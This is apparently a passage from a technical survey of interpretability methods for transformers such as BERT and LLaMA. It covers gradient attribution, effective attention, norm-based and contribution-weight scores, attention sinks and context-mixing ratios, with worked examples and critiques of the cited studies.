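If a hidden state keeps nothing from the context and only a tenth of its token's input vector $x$, it equals $0.1\,x$. Cosine distance ignores length, so the cosine between $0.1\,x$ and $x$ is 1, and a search for the nearest input vector finds $x$ whatever the context was.

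The separation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose $x$ and $c$ both have length 1, and a tenth of the context's length leaks into the token's subspace, at right angles to $x$. The cosine falls to $0.1 / \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.74$, and the search still succeeds if every other token in the text is further away. If half of the context's length leaked instead, the cosine would be only about 0.22.

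The example shows that a small share and a high recovery rate are compatible, but BERT may not work this way. BERT's input vectors and hidden states both have 768 numbers, so a $U$ that preserved the entire input vector would leave no room for $V$. BERT could preserve only some of each input vector's directions, since a map does not need all of them to pick one token out of 58. Recovery can also succeed with a low own-token share and no protected subspace if BERT predicts the token again from its context.

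### Sensitivity, size and cost

The 10.7% for layer 12 depends on a choice in the formula, which adds up the lengths of the gradients. Suppose the 57 other tokens in a text all have gradients of length 1. For a share of 10.7%, the token at the position then needs a gradient of length 6.8. If one disturbs all 58 input vectors at random by the same small amount, the effects partly cancel and only their squares add up. On average, the token at the position then causes

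$$\frac{6.8^2}{6.8^2 + 57 \times 1^2} \approx 45\%$$

of the squared change in the hidden state. Real contexts are less even, which lowers this figure, but a share can clearly look small because the score adds up many weak influences as if they all pushed the same way.

This may also explain part of a disagreement about single layers. By Hidden Token Attribution, 69% of a typical hidden state comes from other tokens after one layer, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the length of the context's combined vector, found an average context-mixing ratio of about 19%. If the 57 gradients are again equal in size and unrelated in direction, their combined effect in the first layer is only 23% of the total.

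The plain gradient also ignores the size of the input, as the example of the two investments showed. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, therefore multiplied the gradient by the input. They applied the score one layer at a time, from one hidden state to the next:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial e_i^l}{\partial e_j^{l-1}} \odot e_j^{l-1} \right\rVert_F$$

The method multiplies each rate of change by the corresponding input value, then takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared products. Modarressi and colleagues chose this product because gradient times input had been more faithful than the gradient alone in earlier comparisons.

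The weighted version still does not give the vector that one position supplies to another. In a linear layer, that vector is the matrix of rates times the input, and positive and negative products can cancel in the sum. With rates of 1 and −1 and an input of (1, 1), the position supplies zero, but the score is $\sqrt{2}$. The weighting also magnifies the few dimensions with extreme values, such as the one Luo and colleagues found in every layer of BERT.

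Both versions are slow. One backward pass gives the gradients of a single number, and a hidden state has 768 numbers, so one layer of a 58-token text takes 44,544 passes. Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to compute their version for 256 sentences. On the same graphics card, all the other measures they compared, based on attention weights and vector norms, took five seconds in total. They therefore used the gradient score only as a reference for judging the faster measures.

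### From a head's inputs back to the words

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) applied Hidden Token Attribution to single attention heads. Using 1,800 MNLI examples of at most 64 tokens, they computed how much a head's output at each position depends on the hidden states that enter the layer and how much on the original input tokens.

Attention weights agreed closely with the contributions of the entering hidden states. For 90% of the heads, the average correlation was above 0.85. Pascual and colleagues took this as a validation of the gradient score, but much of the agreement follows from the formula. The gradient of a head's output $z_i^h$ with respect to an entering state $e_j$ is

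$$\frac{\partial z_i^h}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_{i,j}^h \, W_V^h + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \alpha_{i,m}^h}{\partial e_j} \, v_m^h$$

Since $W_V^h$ is the same for every $j$, the length of $\alpha_{i,j}^h W_V^h$ is proportional to the attention weight. Only the sum that follows it, the effect of $e_j$ on the attention weights themselves, can lower the correlation, and the result shows that this effect is usually small. The result is weak evidence that the score works across twelve layers. Attention weights and gradients could also agree where both are wrong, because neither includes the size of the vector that a position supplies.

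The agreement no longer held when Pascual and colleagues measured the contributions of the input tokens. After only four layers, the correlation between attention weights and input contributions was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. A head's attention weights in the upper layers therefore show which positions it reads from, but reveal very little about which words the information came from.

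Attention and input contributions differ in direction. Heads in the lower layers attended mostly to earlier positions and heads in the upper layers mostly to later ones, as they also did in German and Arabic versions of BERT. Input contributions were much more evenly balanced between left and right, especially after layer 4, and showed no such reversal. Pascual and colleagues explained that later positions already contained context from their left, so a head that attends to the right also collects information from the left.

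Many heads attended almost entirely to [CLS] and [SEP], but their input contributions were spread over the text, with more weight on nearby tokens. Pascual and colleagues concluded that BERT stores general context at [SEP], and that a head that appears to attend to a punctuation-like token is gathering context from across the text. In the first four layers, some heads' attention and input contributions were both limited to one sentence of the pair, so the context up to that point had come mainly from within each sentence.

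### Token and context in newer models

More recent measurements come mostly from decoder models and define the token's contribution differently. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures it as a share of variance. Oskin trained a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, put different tokens at one fixed position in different contexts, and recorded the value vectors that the attention heads computed there. The "token share" is the fraction of the variance in these vectors that comes from the token rather than its context. It was 100% in the first layer, because no mixing had happened yet, and ranged from 61% to 98% in the layers above.

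These shares are far higher than the 10.7% for BERT, but the two measures are not comparable. A share of variance uses squares, which can lower or raise the token's part. In the example $h = 0.1\,Ux + 0.9\,Vc$, the token would have $0.1^2 / (0.1^2 + 0.9^2) \approx 1.2\%$ of the variance if $x$ and $c$ varied equally. With 57 weak contributors, squaring raised the token's part from 10.7% to 45%. Oskin's method also puts tokens into contexts where they would rarely occur. This makes the token vary more independently of its context than in real text, and probably raises its share. The method measures what attention heads read from a hidden state, not the whole vector. The feed-forward networks, which read the vector after attention has added context, had lower token shares at 10 of the 12 layers.

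In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the token's embedding, including its position vector, from the vectors that enter the feed-forward networks of GPT-2 Medium, and measured the length of the remainder. The embedding has a length of about 3.1. The remainder, which Balogh calls the contextual part, grows from 6.3 in the lowest layer measured to 9.7 in the last. But it includes everything that the layers have computed from the token itself, so the feed-forward networks would produce a large "contextual" part even in a model that never moved information between positions.

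The two parts had a cosine of about −0.35, from which Balogh concluded that the context actively overwrites the token's identity. Arithmetic suggests a weaker reading. With lengths of 3.1 and 9.7, the dot product of the whole vector with the embedding is

$$3.1^2 - 0.35 \times 3.1 \times 9.7 \approx -0.9$$

which corresponds to a cosine of only about −0.03. At the last layer, then, the vector is almost at right angles to the embedding. Subtracting the embedding from any such vector leaves a remainder that points partly the opposite way, whether or not the model has overwritten anything.

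A hidden state can still encode its token after losing the direction of the token's embedding. In Oskin's model, the hidden state's alignment with the token at its position started at 0.45 and disappeared within one layer, yet the token accounted for at least 61% of the variation in what the heads read. The model had apparently moved the information into other directions. BERT seems to do something similar in its upper layers, where the input vector nearest to a hidden state is often the wrong one unless a trained map transforms the hidden state first.

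Any division into token and context also has to put their joint effect somewhere. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, gave this effect a term of its own. They averaged the hidden states of each word $w$ in each grammatical class $g$, such as "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb, and split the averages as follows:

$$M(w, g) = \mu + \alpha(w) + \beta(g) + \gamma(w, g)$$

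Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ is what a word keeps across classes, $\beta$ is what a class adds to every word, and $\gamma$ is specific to the combination of word and class. In six pretrained models, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were nearly orthogonal, much as in the example with $U$ and $V$. But $\gamma$ was always present, grew with depth and overlapped with both. Context here means only the grammatical class, and the method removes all other differences between sentences as noise.

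The word "token" can also refer to the next token in the text rather than the input token, as it does in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026). The paper reports that 79% to 91% of the variance near the last layer of most models tested comes from differences in context among hidden states with the same next token. These figures therefore do not measure how much of the input token remains.

In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether value vectors, the vectors that attention heads transport, need to contain context. They trained 12-layer decoders in which the value vectors of the last four layers came only from the token's own embedding. The error on new text fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. When they reused the first layer's value vectors in all twelve layers, the error rose to 0.872. When the model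 could weight both kinds of value vector, it relied mostly on the context-free kind in the last four layers, and the contextual kind brought no further improvement.

A larger model with 780 million parameters also did better on average across 21 benchmarks when it looked up a separate learned value vector for each token in the last third of its layers than when it used ordinary attention throughout. This suggests that much of the context in the value vectors of deep layers is unnecessary, though it does not measure the token's share in an ordinary hidden state. The queries and keys in He and colleagues' models still come from mixed hidden states, so context affects which positions a head attends to, but in the last third of the layers the value vectors encode only the tokens at those positions.

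## Do attention weights show how much each token contributes?

Attention weights don't reliably show how much each token contributes, even though a head's weights are positive and sum to one at every position, as shares would. Above the first layer they can't be shares of the input words, because the vectors they multiply are already mixed. They are also unreliable as shares of the vectors that enter the layer, because different sets of weights can give exactly the same output and a large weight adds little if it multiplies a short vector.

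### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that in a long text, a head's output does not determine its attention weights. Take a single head and stack its transformed vectors $f(e_1), \dots, f(e_n)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the attention weights at each position. The head's output is then $AT$, and at a single position with weights $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$ it is $\alpha T$. In BERT-base, each row of $T$ comes from a value vector of only 64 numbers, so the rows span at most 64 dimensions:

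$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(n, 64)$$

Adding a vector $d$ to the weights changes the output by $dT$, so the output stays the same if $dT = 0$. Such vectors form the left null space of $T$, which has $n - \text{rank}(T)$ dimensions. With 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 64 independent directions without changing the output.

Attention weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $d$ must sum to zero. This is one more equation, which removes at most one direction and leaves at least 63. Finally, no weight may fall below zero. The softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so there is always room for a small step, and the largest step in the direction $d$ is

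$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, d_j < 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{-d_j}$$

Infinitely many sets of weights thus give the same head output, though they may all be very similar. If one weight is close to one and the others are close to zero, most directions allow only a tiny change in the weights.

Very different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head's value vectors each contain a single number, and three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 or of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 also give 0.2. The third token's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.8 without changing the output, as long as the other two weights adjust to match.

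In BERT, this freedom normally exists only in texts of more than 65 tokens. In shorter texts, the transformed vectors are usually linearly independent, so only one set of weights produces the output. "My dog is hairy", with six tokens, and the average MRPC sentence pair, with 58, are both below this limit.

### Could the head produce the other weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof ignores where attention weights come from. A head computes them from dot products between queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so the matrix of dot products also has a rank of at most 64. For a head to produce an alternative matrix of weights $A'$, there must be a matrix $L$ within this limit whose softmax is $A'$:

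$$L_{i,j} = \log A'_{i,j} + c_i, \qquad \text{rank}(L) \le 64$$

The constants $c_i$ are free because adding the same number to a whole row does not change its softmax.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative weight matrices that met all the conditions in the original proof. All of these required a full-rank matrix $L$, so the head could not have produced them. This doesn't show that the real weights are unique, because matrices built at random almost always have full rank, and special alternatives within the head's rank limit could still exist.

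A count of dimensions suggests that such alternatives are rare close to the real weights. If the keys and value vectors stay fixed, the weights at a position can change only through its query, which has 64 numbers. The weighted sum of value vectors also has 64 numbers, so changing the weights slightly through the query would generally change the head's output too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also proposed shortening the keys, which makes alternative weights harder to produce, and lengthening the value vectors to 512 numbers, which removes the null space for longer texts (up to about 380 tokens in their trained model). Neither change reduced accuracy on ten text classification datasets. On the film reviews, the ordinary design scored 80.3% with keys of 64 numbers and 88.4% with keys of a single number. With the longer value vectors and 64-number keys, the score was 87.7%. One-number keys do so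 well on this task that it probably depends little on attention, so these results may not carry over to a model like BERT.

The objection limits what the proof shows about rival explanations. Anyone who runs BERT can see the one set of weights it actually used. The null space is still a problem because part of the variation in these weights has no effect on the head's output.

### Effective attention

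Brunner and colleagues proposed removing this part. They split the weights into a component inside the null space and a component at right angles to it, and named the second one effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A)$$

Here $\text{LN}(T)$ is the left null space of $T$, and the projection acts on each row of $A$. Effective attention gives the same output as the original weights because the removed component adds nothing to it. However, the effective attention weights may not sum to one and can be negative.

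In the invented head, effective attention changes the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The third token correctly gets zero, since its transformed vector is zero. The second token lowered the output by 0.3, but multiplying its effective weight of −0.1 by its vector of −1 gives 0.1, as if it had raised the output. Effective attention is the shortest vector of weights that gives the head's output, and the head may have reached that output in a different way. It is good for finding weights that have no effect, but it is a poor measure of what each token contributed.

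In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) wanted weights that people could still read as probabilities. Their "efficient attention" removes only components of the weights that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the new weights still sum to one. They also claim to prove that the new weights are never negative, but this is false in general. For example, if the weights in the invented head are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention turns them into about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

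Brunner and colleagues had considered this version and decided against it. They argued that $T$ alone determines whether a component affects the output, and that the signs of effective weights might contain useful information.

### The attention on [SEP]

One striking use of effective attention concerns the [SEP] token. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on about 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so evenly spread attention would give [SEP] about 1.6%.

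One explanation, which Pascual and colleagues later adopted, was that [SEP] stores context from the whole passage. But more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to the two [SEP] tokens, so [SEP] collected little from the passage in those layers. Clark and colleagues suspected instead that a head attends to [SEP] when the head's function does not apply, which they called a "no-op". In one head of layer 8, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Gradients supported this idea, since from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] had very little effect on BERT's error in predicting masked words.

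When Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for the same passages, the peak at [SEP] disappeared, as did a later peak at full stops and commas in layers 10 to 12. In one head of layer 4, the strongest remaining off-diagonal link, which the original weights had obscured, was between "make" and an occurrence of "them" 48 positions away. That "them" refers to the same people as the object of "make", though Brunner and colleagues warned against reading much into one example.

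The algebra suggests why [SEP] loses its weight. A vector at right angles to the null space is a combination of the columns of $T$, so for each position there is a single vector $w$ that gives all the effective weights:

$$\alpha_j^{\perp} = f(e_j) \cdot w$$

In a long text, a token with a short transformed vector tends to get a small effective weight. In a text of up to 64 tokens, however, effective attention is normally identical to ordinary attention, so any peak at [SEP] remains unchanged. Nothing suggests that BERT uses [SEP] differently in a text of 60 tokens than in one of 128, so the disappearance of the peak in longer texts depends partly on the dimension of the null space.

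Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison of ordinary and effective attention on five tasks, using a BERT-base model fine-tuned on each. They sorted the attention maps by pattern with a classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled maps of ordinary attention. On MRPC, vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to special tokens, made up 31.8% of the maps for ordinary attention and 13.0% for effective attention. Block patterns, which show attention within each sentence, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] shifted from [SEP] and punctuation towards nouns, verbs and pronouns on most tasks. The weight on [CLS] itself hardly changed, although it had vanished in Brunner and colleagues' single example. Calculating effective attention roughly doubled the running time.

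The changes on MRPC are surprisingly large for a dataset whose examples average 58 tokens. Sun and Marasović set the maximum length to 128. If their program padded shorter texts to that length, as is common, the padding would have added rows to $T$ and created a null space that the text alone does not have. This could explain part of the changes. The classifier had also not been trained on maps with negative values.

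### Multiplying the weight by the vector's length

Kobayashi and colleagues dealt with the other problem, that weights leave out the vectors they multiply. Their norm-based analysis scores position $j$ by the length of what it adds to the head's output at position $i$:

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, f(e_j) \right\rVert = \alpha_{i,j} \left\lVert f(e_j) \right\rVert$$

In a hypothetical example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 gives a score of 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.5. Deleting a position's vector from the sum without changing any weights moves the head's output by a distance exactly equal to that position's score.

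They applied the analysis to BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues used, averaging 122 tokens each. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the vectors entering the layers, this ratio averaged only 12%, so most of the spread comes from the heads' own matrices, which stretch some directions more than others.

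The 22% spread matters because it is related to attention weight. A random spread of that size would change few conclusions, because attention weights differ from each other by far more. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. When [SEP] gets a large weight, its vector is usually short, which largely offsets the weight. By the norm-based score, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation contribute little in most layers.

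This supports the "no-op" idea and explains how it works. A head's weights must sum to one, so the head can't give every position a low weight, but it can add almost nothing by giving most of the weight to a token with a short vector. Unlike effective attention, the norm-based score shows this in short texts too.

The norm-based result for [CLS] disagrees with that of Sun and Marasović, who found that effective attention left the attention weight on [CLS] almost unchanged. This may be due to a difference in models, since Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT as Google released it. Further training on a classification task changes the role of [CLS], because the classifier uses the output at that position to make its prediction.

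Frequent words also have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's place in the frequency list and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. An attention map therefore tends to overstate how much words like "the" contribute compared with rarer words.

These scores measure only what the attention heads add to a token's vector. The 2021 follow-up also analyzes the residual connection and normalization, which determine how much of the old vector remains.

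### A test with known answers

BERT has no list of correct contributions, but translation comes closer to having one. People can mark which words correspond in a German sentence and its English translation, then check whether a translation model's attention gives the same pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model five times from different random starting points. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, using either the attention weight alone or the norm-based score.

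At each step, a translation model takes in the English word it has just written and predicts the next one. It is not obvious which of these two words its attention should match, so the researchers tried both. The table gives the alignment error rate for the best layer, averaged over the five models, where lower is better.

| English word to match | Weight alone | Weight times length |
|---|---|---|
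| The word the model predicts | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word it has just taken in | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including the length helped in both cases, but choosing the right English word to match made a much larger difference. Earlier studies that found attention to be a poor guide to word alignment had matched it to the predicted word, so the weights only partly explain their poor results. For comparison, the standard word-alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

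Finding the best layer also normally requires the correct answers. Kobayashi and colleagues could find it without them when they matched the word the model had just taken in, because it was the layer with the highest average norm-based score. When they matched the predicted word, the same rule chose a layer with an error rate of 83.0.

### Vectors that cancel out

Norm-based scores measure the length of the vector each token adds but ignore its direction, so tokens can score highly even when their vectors cancel. Suppose three tokens add the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) to a head's output. The first two have the largest scores, 3 each, but they cancel, and the output is (0, 1), exactly what the third token added. Kobayashi and colleagues can account for cancellation between heads by adding up a token's vectors from all the heads before measuring the length, but this doesn't account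 for cancellation between different tokens.

One remedy is to measure how far each vector is from the output, as the method ALTI does. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, instead measure how much of each vector points in the direction of the output. With $a_i$ for the output of all the heads together at position $i$, the contribution weight of position $j$ in head $h$ is

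$$\hat{c}_{i,j}^{\,h} = \frac{a_i \cdot \alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(e_j)}{\lVert a_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{i,j}^h \; \frac{\lVert f^h(e_j) \rVert}{\lVert a_i \rVert} \; \cos\left(a_i,\, f^h(e_j)\right)$$

The second form shows the three factors: the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output, and its alignment with the output. The contribution weights sum to one over all heads and positions. A negative weight means the vector has a component pointing opposite to the output. In the three-token example, the contribution weights are 0, 0 and 1.

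A token with a contribution weight of zero can still affect the output. Deleting only the first token's vector moves the output a long way, from (0, 1) to (−3, 1). The norm-based score measures the full distance the output moves when one vector is deleted, while the contribution weight counts only the part of that movement along the output's direction. Deleting the first two tokens' vectors together leaves the output unchanged, as their contribution weights of zero suggest. A test that removes many tokens at once may therefore favour contribution weights.

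### Removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran such a test on four decoder models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used mathematical word problems and web pages of up to 512 tokens. In every layer and head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own and later positions, ignoring the sign. They then set the transformed vectors of a chosen percentage of tokens to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones.

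On the word problems, contribution weights did best for every model and at every percentage, and attention weights alone did worst. Multiplying the attention weights by vector length improved the results, and adding direction improved them the most. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values. The order was mostly the same on the web pages. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks with a higher percentage of tokens removed when the tokens with the lowest contribution weights were removed first than when the other scores were used.

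The paper reports that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the first token of each text excluded, attention weights alone explain 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Attention times relative length explains 58%, and attention times alignment explains 83%. These figures show that direction varies in ways that attention weights and lengths don't capture. They are not evidence that the contribution weight is the right measure, because it is defined as the product of all three factors.

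In these models, the first token is much like [SEP] in BERT, in that its share of the attention is much larger than its contribution weight. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it receives 70.8% of the attention on average, but its contribution weight is only 14.2%. In the version with 1 billion parameters, the figures are 63.2% and 24.3%. The paper's table lists the same figures for a model with 3 billion parameters as for the 8B model, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

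The main removal test did not remove such tokens, known as attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed their removal, deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. By the test's rule, this damage should count in favour of attention weights, but the researchers counted it against the weights because sinks carry no meaning of their own. That is reasonable for finding out which words matter, but less so for finding out what the model's computation depends on.

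Their further experiments suggest that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. The first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of the other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), which are slightly aligned with each other (about 0.2). When they gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. They concluded that the sink counteracts the combined effect of many small attention weights, which would otherwise push the output in the direction that the other tokens share.

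If [SEP] works in the same way, attention to it is only partly a "no-op", because a short vector with a large weight could still cancel unwanted additions from the rest of the text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone expect their measure to work for encoders such as BERT, but they tested only decoders. Clark and colleagues found small gradients for attention to [SEP], which is some evidence that it doesn't play an important role of this kind in BERT, although gradients measure only the effect of small changes.

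## How much does one whole layer mix?

Norm-based scores for attention heads leave out a position's old vector, which the residual connection adds to the heads' output before the layer normalizes the sum. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to include the residual connection and the normalization. They found that in BERT-base, on average, only about 19% of the normalized vector comes from other positions, although those positions receive 97% of the heads' attention. The 19% figure covers only the part of the layer before the feed-forward network, and researchers disagree about whether it means that BERT mixes in little context.

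### Splitting a normalized vector by source

The analysis needs a sum with a separate term for each position. Let $t_{i,j}$ be everything that position $j$ adds to position $i$ through the twelve heads:

$$t_{i,j} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, f^h(e_j)$$

The residual connection only adds another vector, $e_i$, which comes from position $i$ and so belongs with $t_{i,i}$. The vector that enters the normalization is therefore

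$$y_i = \underbrace{(e_i + t_{i,i})}_{\text{own part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i} t_{i,j}}_{\text{context}}$$

Normalization looks harder to split, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. But for any given text, $s(y_i)$ is just one number. One can compute it from the full vector and then treat it as a constant. Everything else in the formula splits easily, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and multiplying by $\gamma$ works term by term. For any $y = \sum_k y_k$,

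$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{\sum_k y_k - \sum_k m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta = \sum_k \left( \frac{y_k - m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \right) + \beta$$

The pieces and $\beta$ add up exactly to the real output. The constant $\beta$ is the same for every text and belongs to no position.

The terms in the split add up exactly to the output, but the split does not predict what the output would be without one of them. Suppose the own part is (4, 0, −4), the context is (0, 2, −2), and normalization has no learned rescaling. The sum is (4, 2, −6), with a standard deviation of about 4.32. Dividing the context by this gives its piece of the output, (0, 0.46, −0.46). Without the context, the standard deviation would be 3.27, so the own part would come out larger. Adding the context therefore actually changes the output by (−0.30, 0.46, −0.16).

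### The context-mixing ratio

Write $N_i(v)$ for the piece of the normalized output that comes from a term $v$:

$$N_i(v) = \frac{v - m(v)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma$$

The context-mixing ratio at position $i$ compares the length of the context's piece with the length of the position's own piece:

$$r_i = \frac{\left\lVert N_i\!\left(\sum_{j \ne i} t_{i,j}\right) \right\rVert}{\left\lVert N_i\!\left(\sum_{j \ne i} t_{i,j}\right) \right\rVert + \left\lVert N_i(e_i + t_{i,i}) \right\rVert}$$

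Holding the standard deviation fixed makes the split possible. The standard deviation divides all three lengths, so it cancels out of the ratio. Normalization can change the ratio only by subtracting the means and by scaling some of the 768 dimensions more than others through $\gamma$.

At a position with a ratio of 18.8%, the position's own contribution is 4.3 times as long as the context's. If the two are at right angles, adding the context's contribution turns the position's own vector by only about 13 degrees. The ratio does not depend on this angle. Its context term is the length of the sum of the other positions' vectors, so contributions that cancel each other do not count as mixing.

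### From 97% to 19%

The average for BERT-base depends greatly on which steps the measure includes:

| Included in the measure | Mean context-mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 48.6% |
| Weights, transformed vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalization | 18.8% |

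Measured by attention weights alone, a position takes 2.9% from itself and 97.1% from its context. Including the transformed vectors that the weights multiply lowers the context's share to 85.2%. Part of this drop probably comes from [SEP], whose large weight counts toward the context's share even though its transformed vector is short. Vectors from different positions can also partly cancel when added, which attention weights can't do because they are all positive.

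The 48.6% is half of 97.1%, because attention rollout assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. The measured figure is 22.3%, so this assumption gives the context more than twice its actual share by length. Normalization lowers the ratio a little further, so its mean subtraction and learned weights reduce the context slightly more than the old vector.

Modarressi and colleagues found that the more accurate ratio also leads to better scores for the input tokens. They combined norm-based scores across the layers and compared the results with their gradient scores. The match was worst when they left out the residual connection, better with a fixed ratio of about one half, and best with the ratio measured at each position. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but they account for the residual connection at its actual size, so they are a reasonable check on this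 point.

### Model size, masked words and training

Larger models mix less in each layer. The average ratio was 37% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 15% in BERT-large, which has 24. BERT-large can still add as much context overall because it has many more layers. If each layer kept a fixed share of the original vector and these shares multiplied, that vector would account for about 40% of the result in BERT-tiny ($0.63^2$) and 2% in BERT-large ($0.85^{24}$). This calculation is crude because it ignores the feed-forward networks and any information that returns to a position after leaving it.

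The ratio was higher at [MASK], between 19% and 30%. It was also related to word frequency in BERT-base but not in smaller BERT models, so this relationship may not be a general feature of the design.

Kobayashi and colleagues attributed the low ratios to BERT's training objective, which rewards keeping a visible token. The higher ratio at [MASK] fits this explanation, because the model has no word to keep there and must predict one from the context. The increase is perhaps surprisingly small, since at least 70% of the normalized vector at [MASK] still counts as the position's own contribution, even though the input contains no information about the missing word except its position.

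Training on masked words may not be the only reason. The residual connection lets each layer make a small correction to a vector instead of building a new one, and a deep network might learn to work this way under many objectives. Comparing models that have the same design but were trained on different tasks would help separate the two explanations.

### Adding the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it can still change the mix. The vector it receives is already a sum of parts from many positions, and the network can make some of these parts larger and others smaller. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) extended the norm-based analysis to this network and to the residual connection and normalization that follow it.

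The difficulty is the GELU function in the middle of the network. For a nonlinear function $g$, the result for a sum is generally not the sum of the results:

$$g(z_1 + \dots + z_n) \ne g(z_1) + \dots + g(z_n)$$

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients for this one step, with zero as the baseline. Because GELU turns zero into zero, the resulting parts add up exactly to its output. They applied the method separately to each of the 3,072 numbers inside the network. Let $z_j$ be the part of one such number that comes from position $j$, and let $S$ be the sum of all the parts. On the straight line from zero to the real input, the gradient with respect to every part is the same, so the integral has a simple solution:

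$$\text{IG}_j = z_j \int_0^1 g'(\tau S) \, d\tau = z_j \, \frac{g(S)}{S}$$

Every part of a given number, including the separate part formed by the learned constants, is thus multiplied by the same factor. This factor is close to one if $S$ is large and positive and close to zero if $S$ is large and negative.

The balance between positions can still change, because the factor differs from one number to the next. Suppose there are only two numbers, and the own part is (−4, 1) and the context is (1, 2). The sums are −3 and 3. GELU almost erases the first number and leaves the second nearly unchanged, so the own part becomes about (0, 1) and the context about (0, 2). The own part was almost twice as long as the context before GELU and is about half as long afterwards.

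Shapley values, like integrated gradients, can divide the output of a nonlinear function. They come from game theory and average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. The two methods gave similar results on BERT-tiny with ten short texts, but for a text of 15 tokens, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes and integrated gradients took less than a second.

### What the feed-forward network changes

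The 2023 experiments covered eleven models trained to predict masked words (including six sizes of BERT) and two decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. The texts were 992 Wikipedia passages and 872 sentences from film reviews. For each text, Kobayashi and colleagues computed a table of how much every position contributed to every other, before and after a component. They took the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two tables and used $1 - \rho$ as the amount of change.

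Averaged over the layers of BERT-base, the feed-forward network changed the pattern by 0.21 and the normalization after it by 0.27. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 0.15 and 0.38. The feed-forward network had its largest effects in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 in BERT-base, and earlier in GPT-2.

These scores are not context-mixing ratios and do not show whether the feed-forward network raises or lowers the 18.8%. In a passage of 122 tokens, only 122 of the table's 14,884 entries describe what a position takes from itself. The score mostly reflects the order of the other entries, many of which must be tiny.

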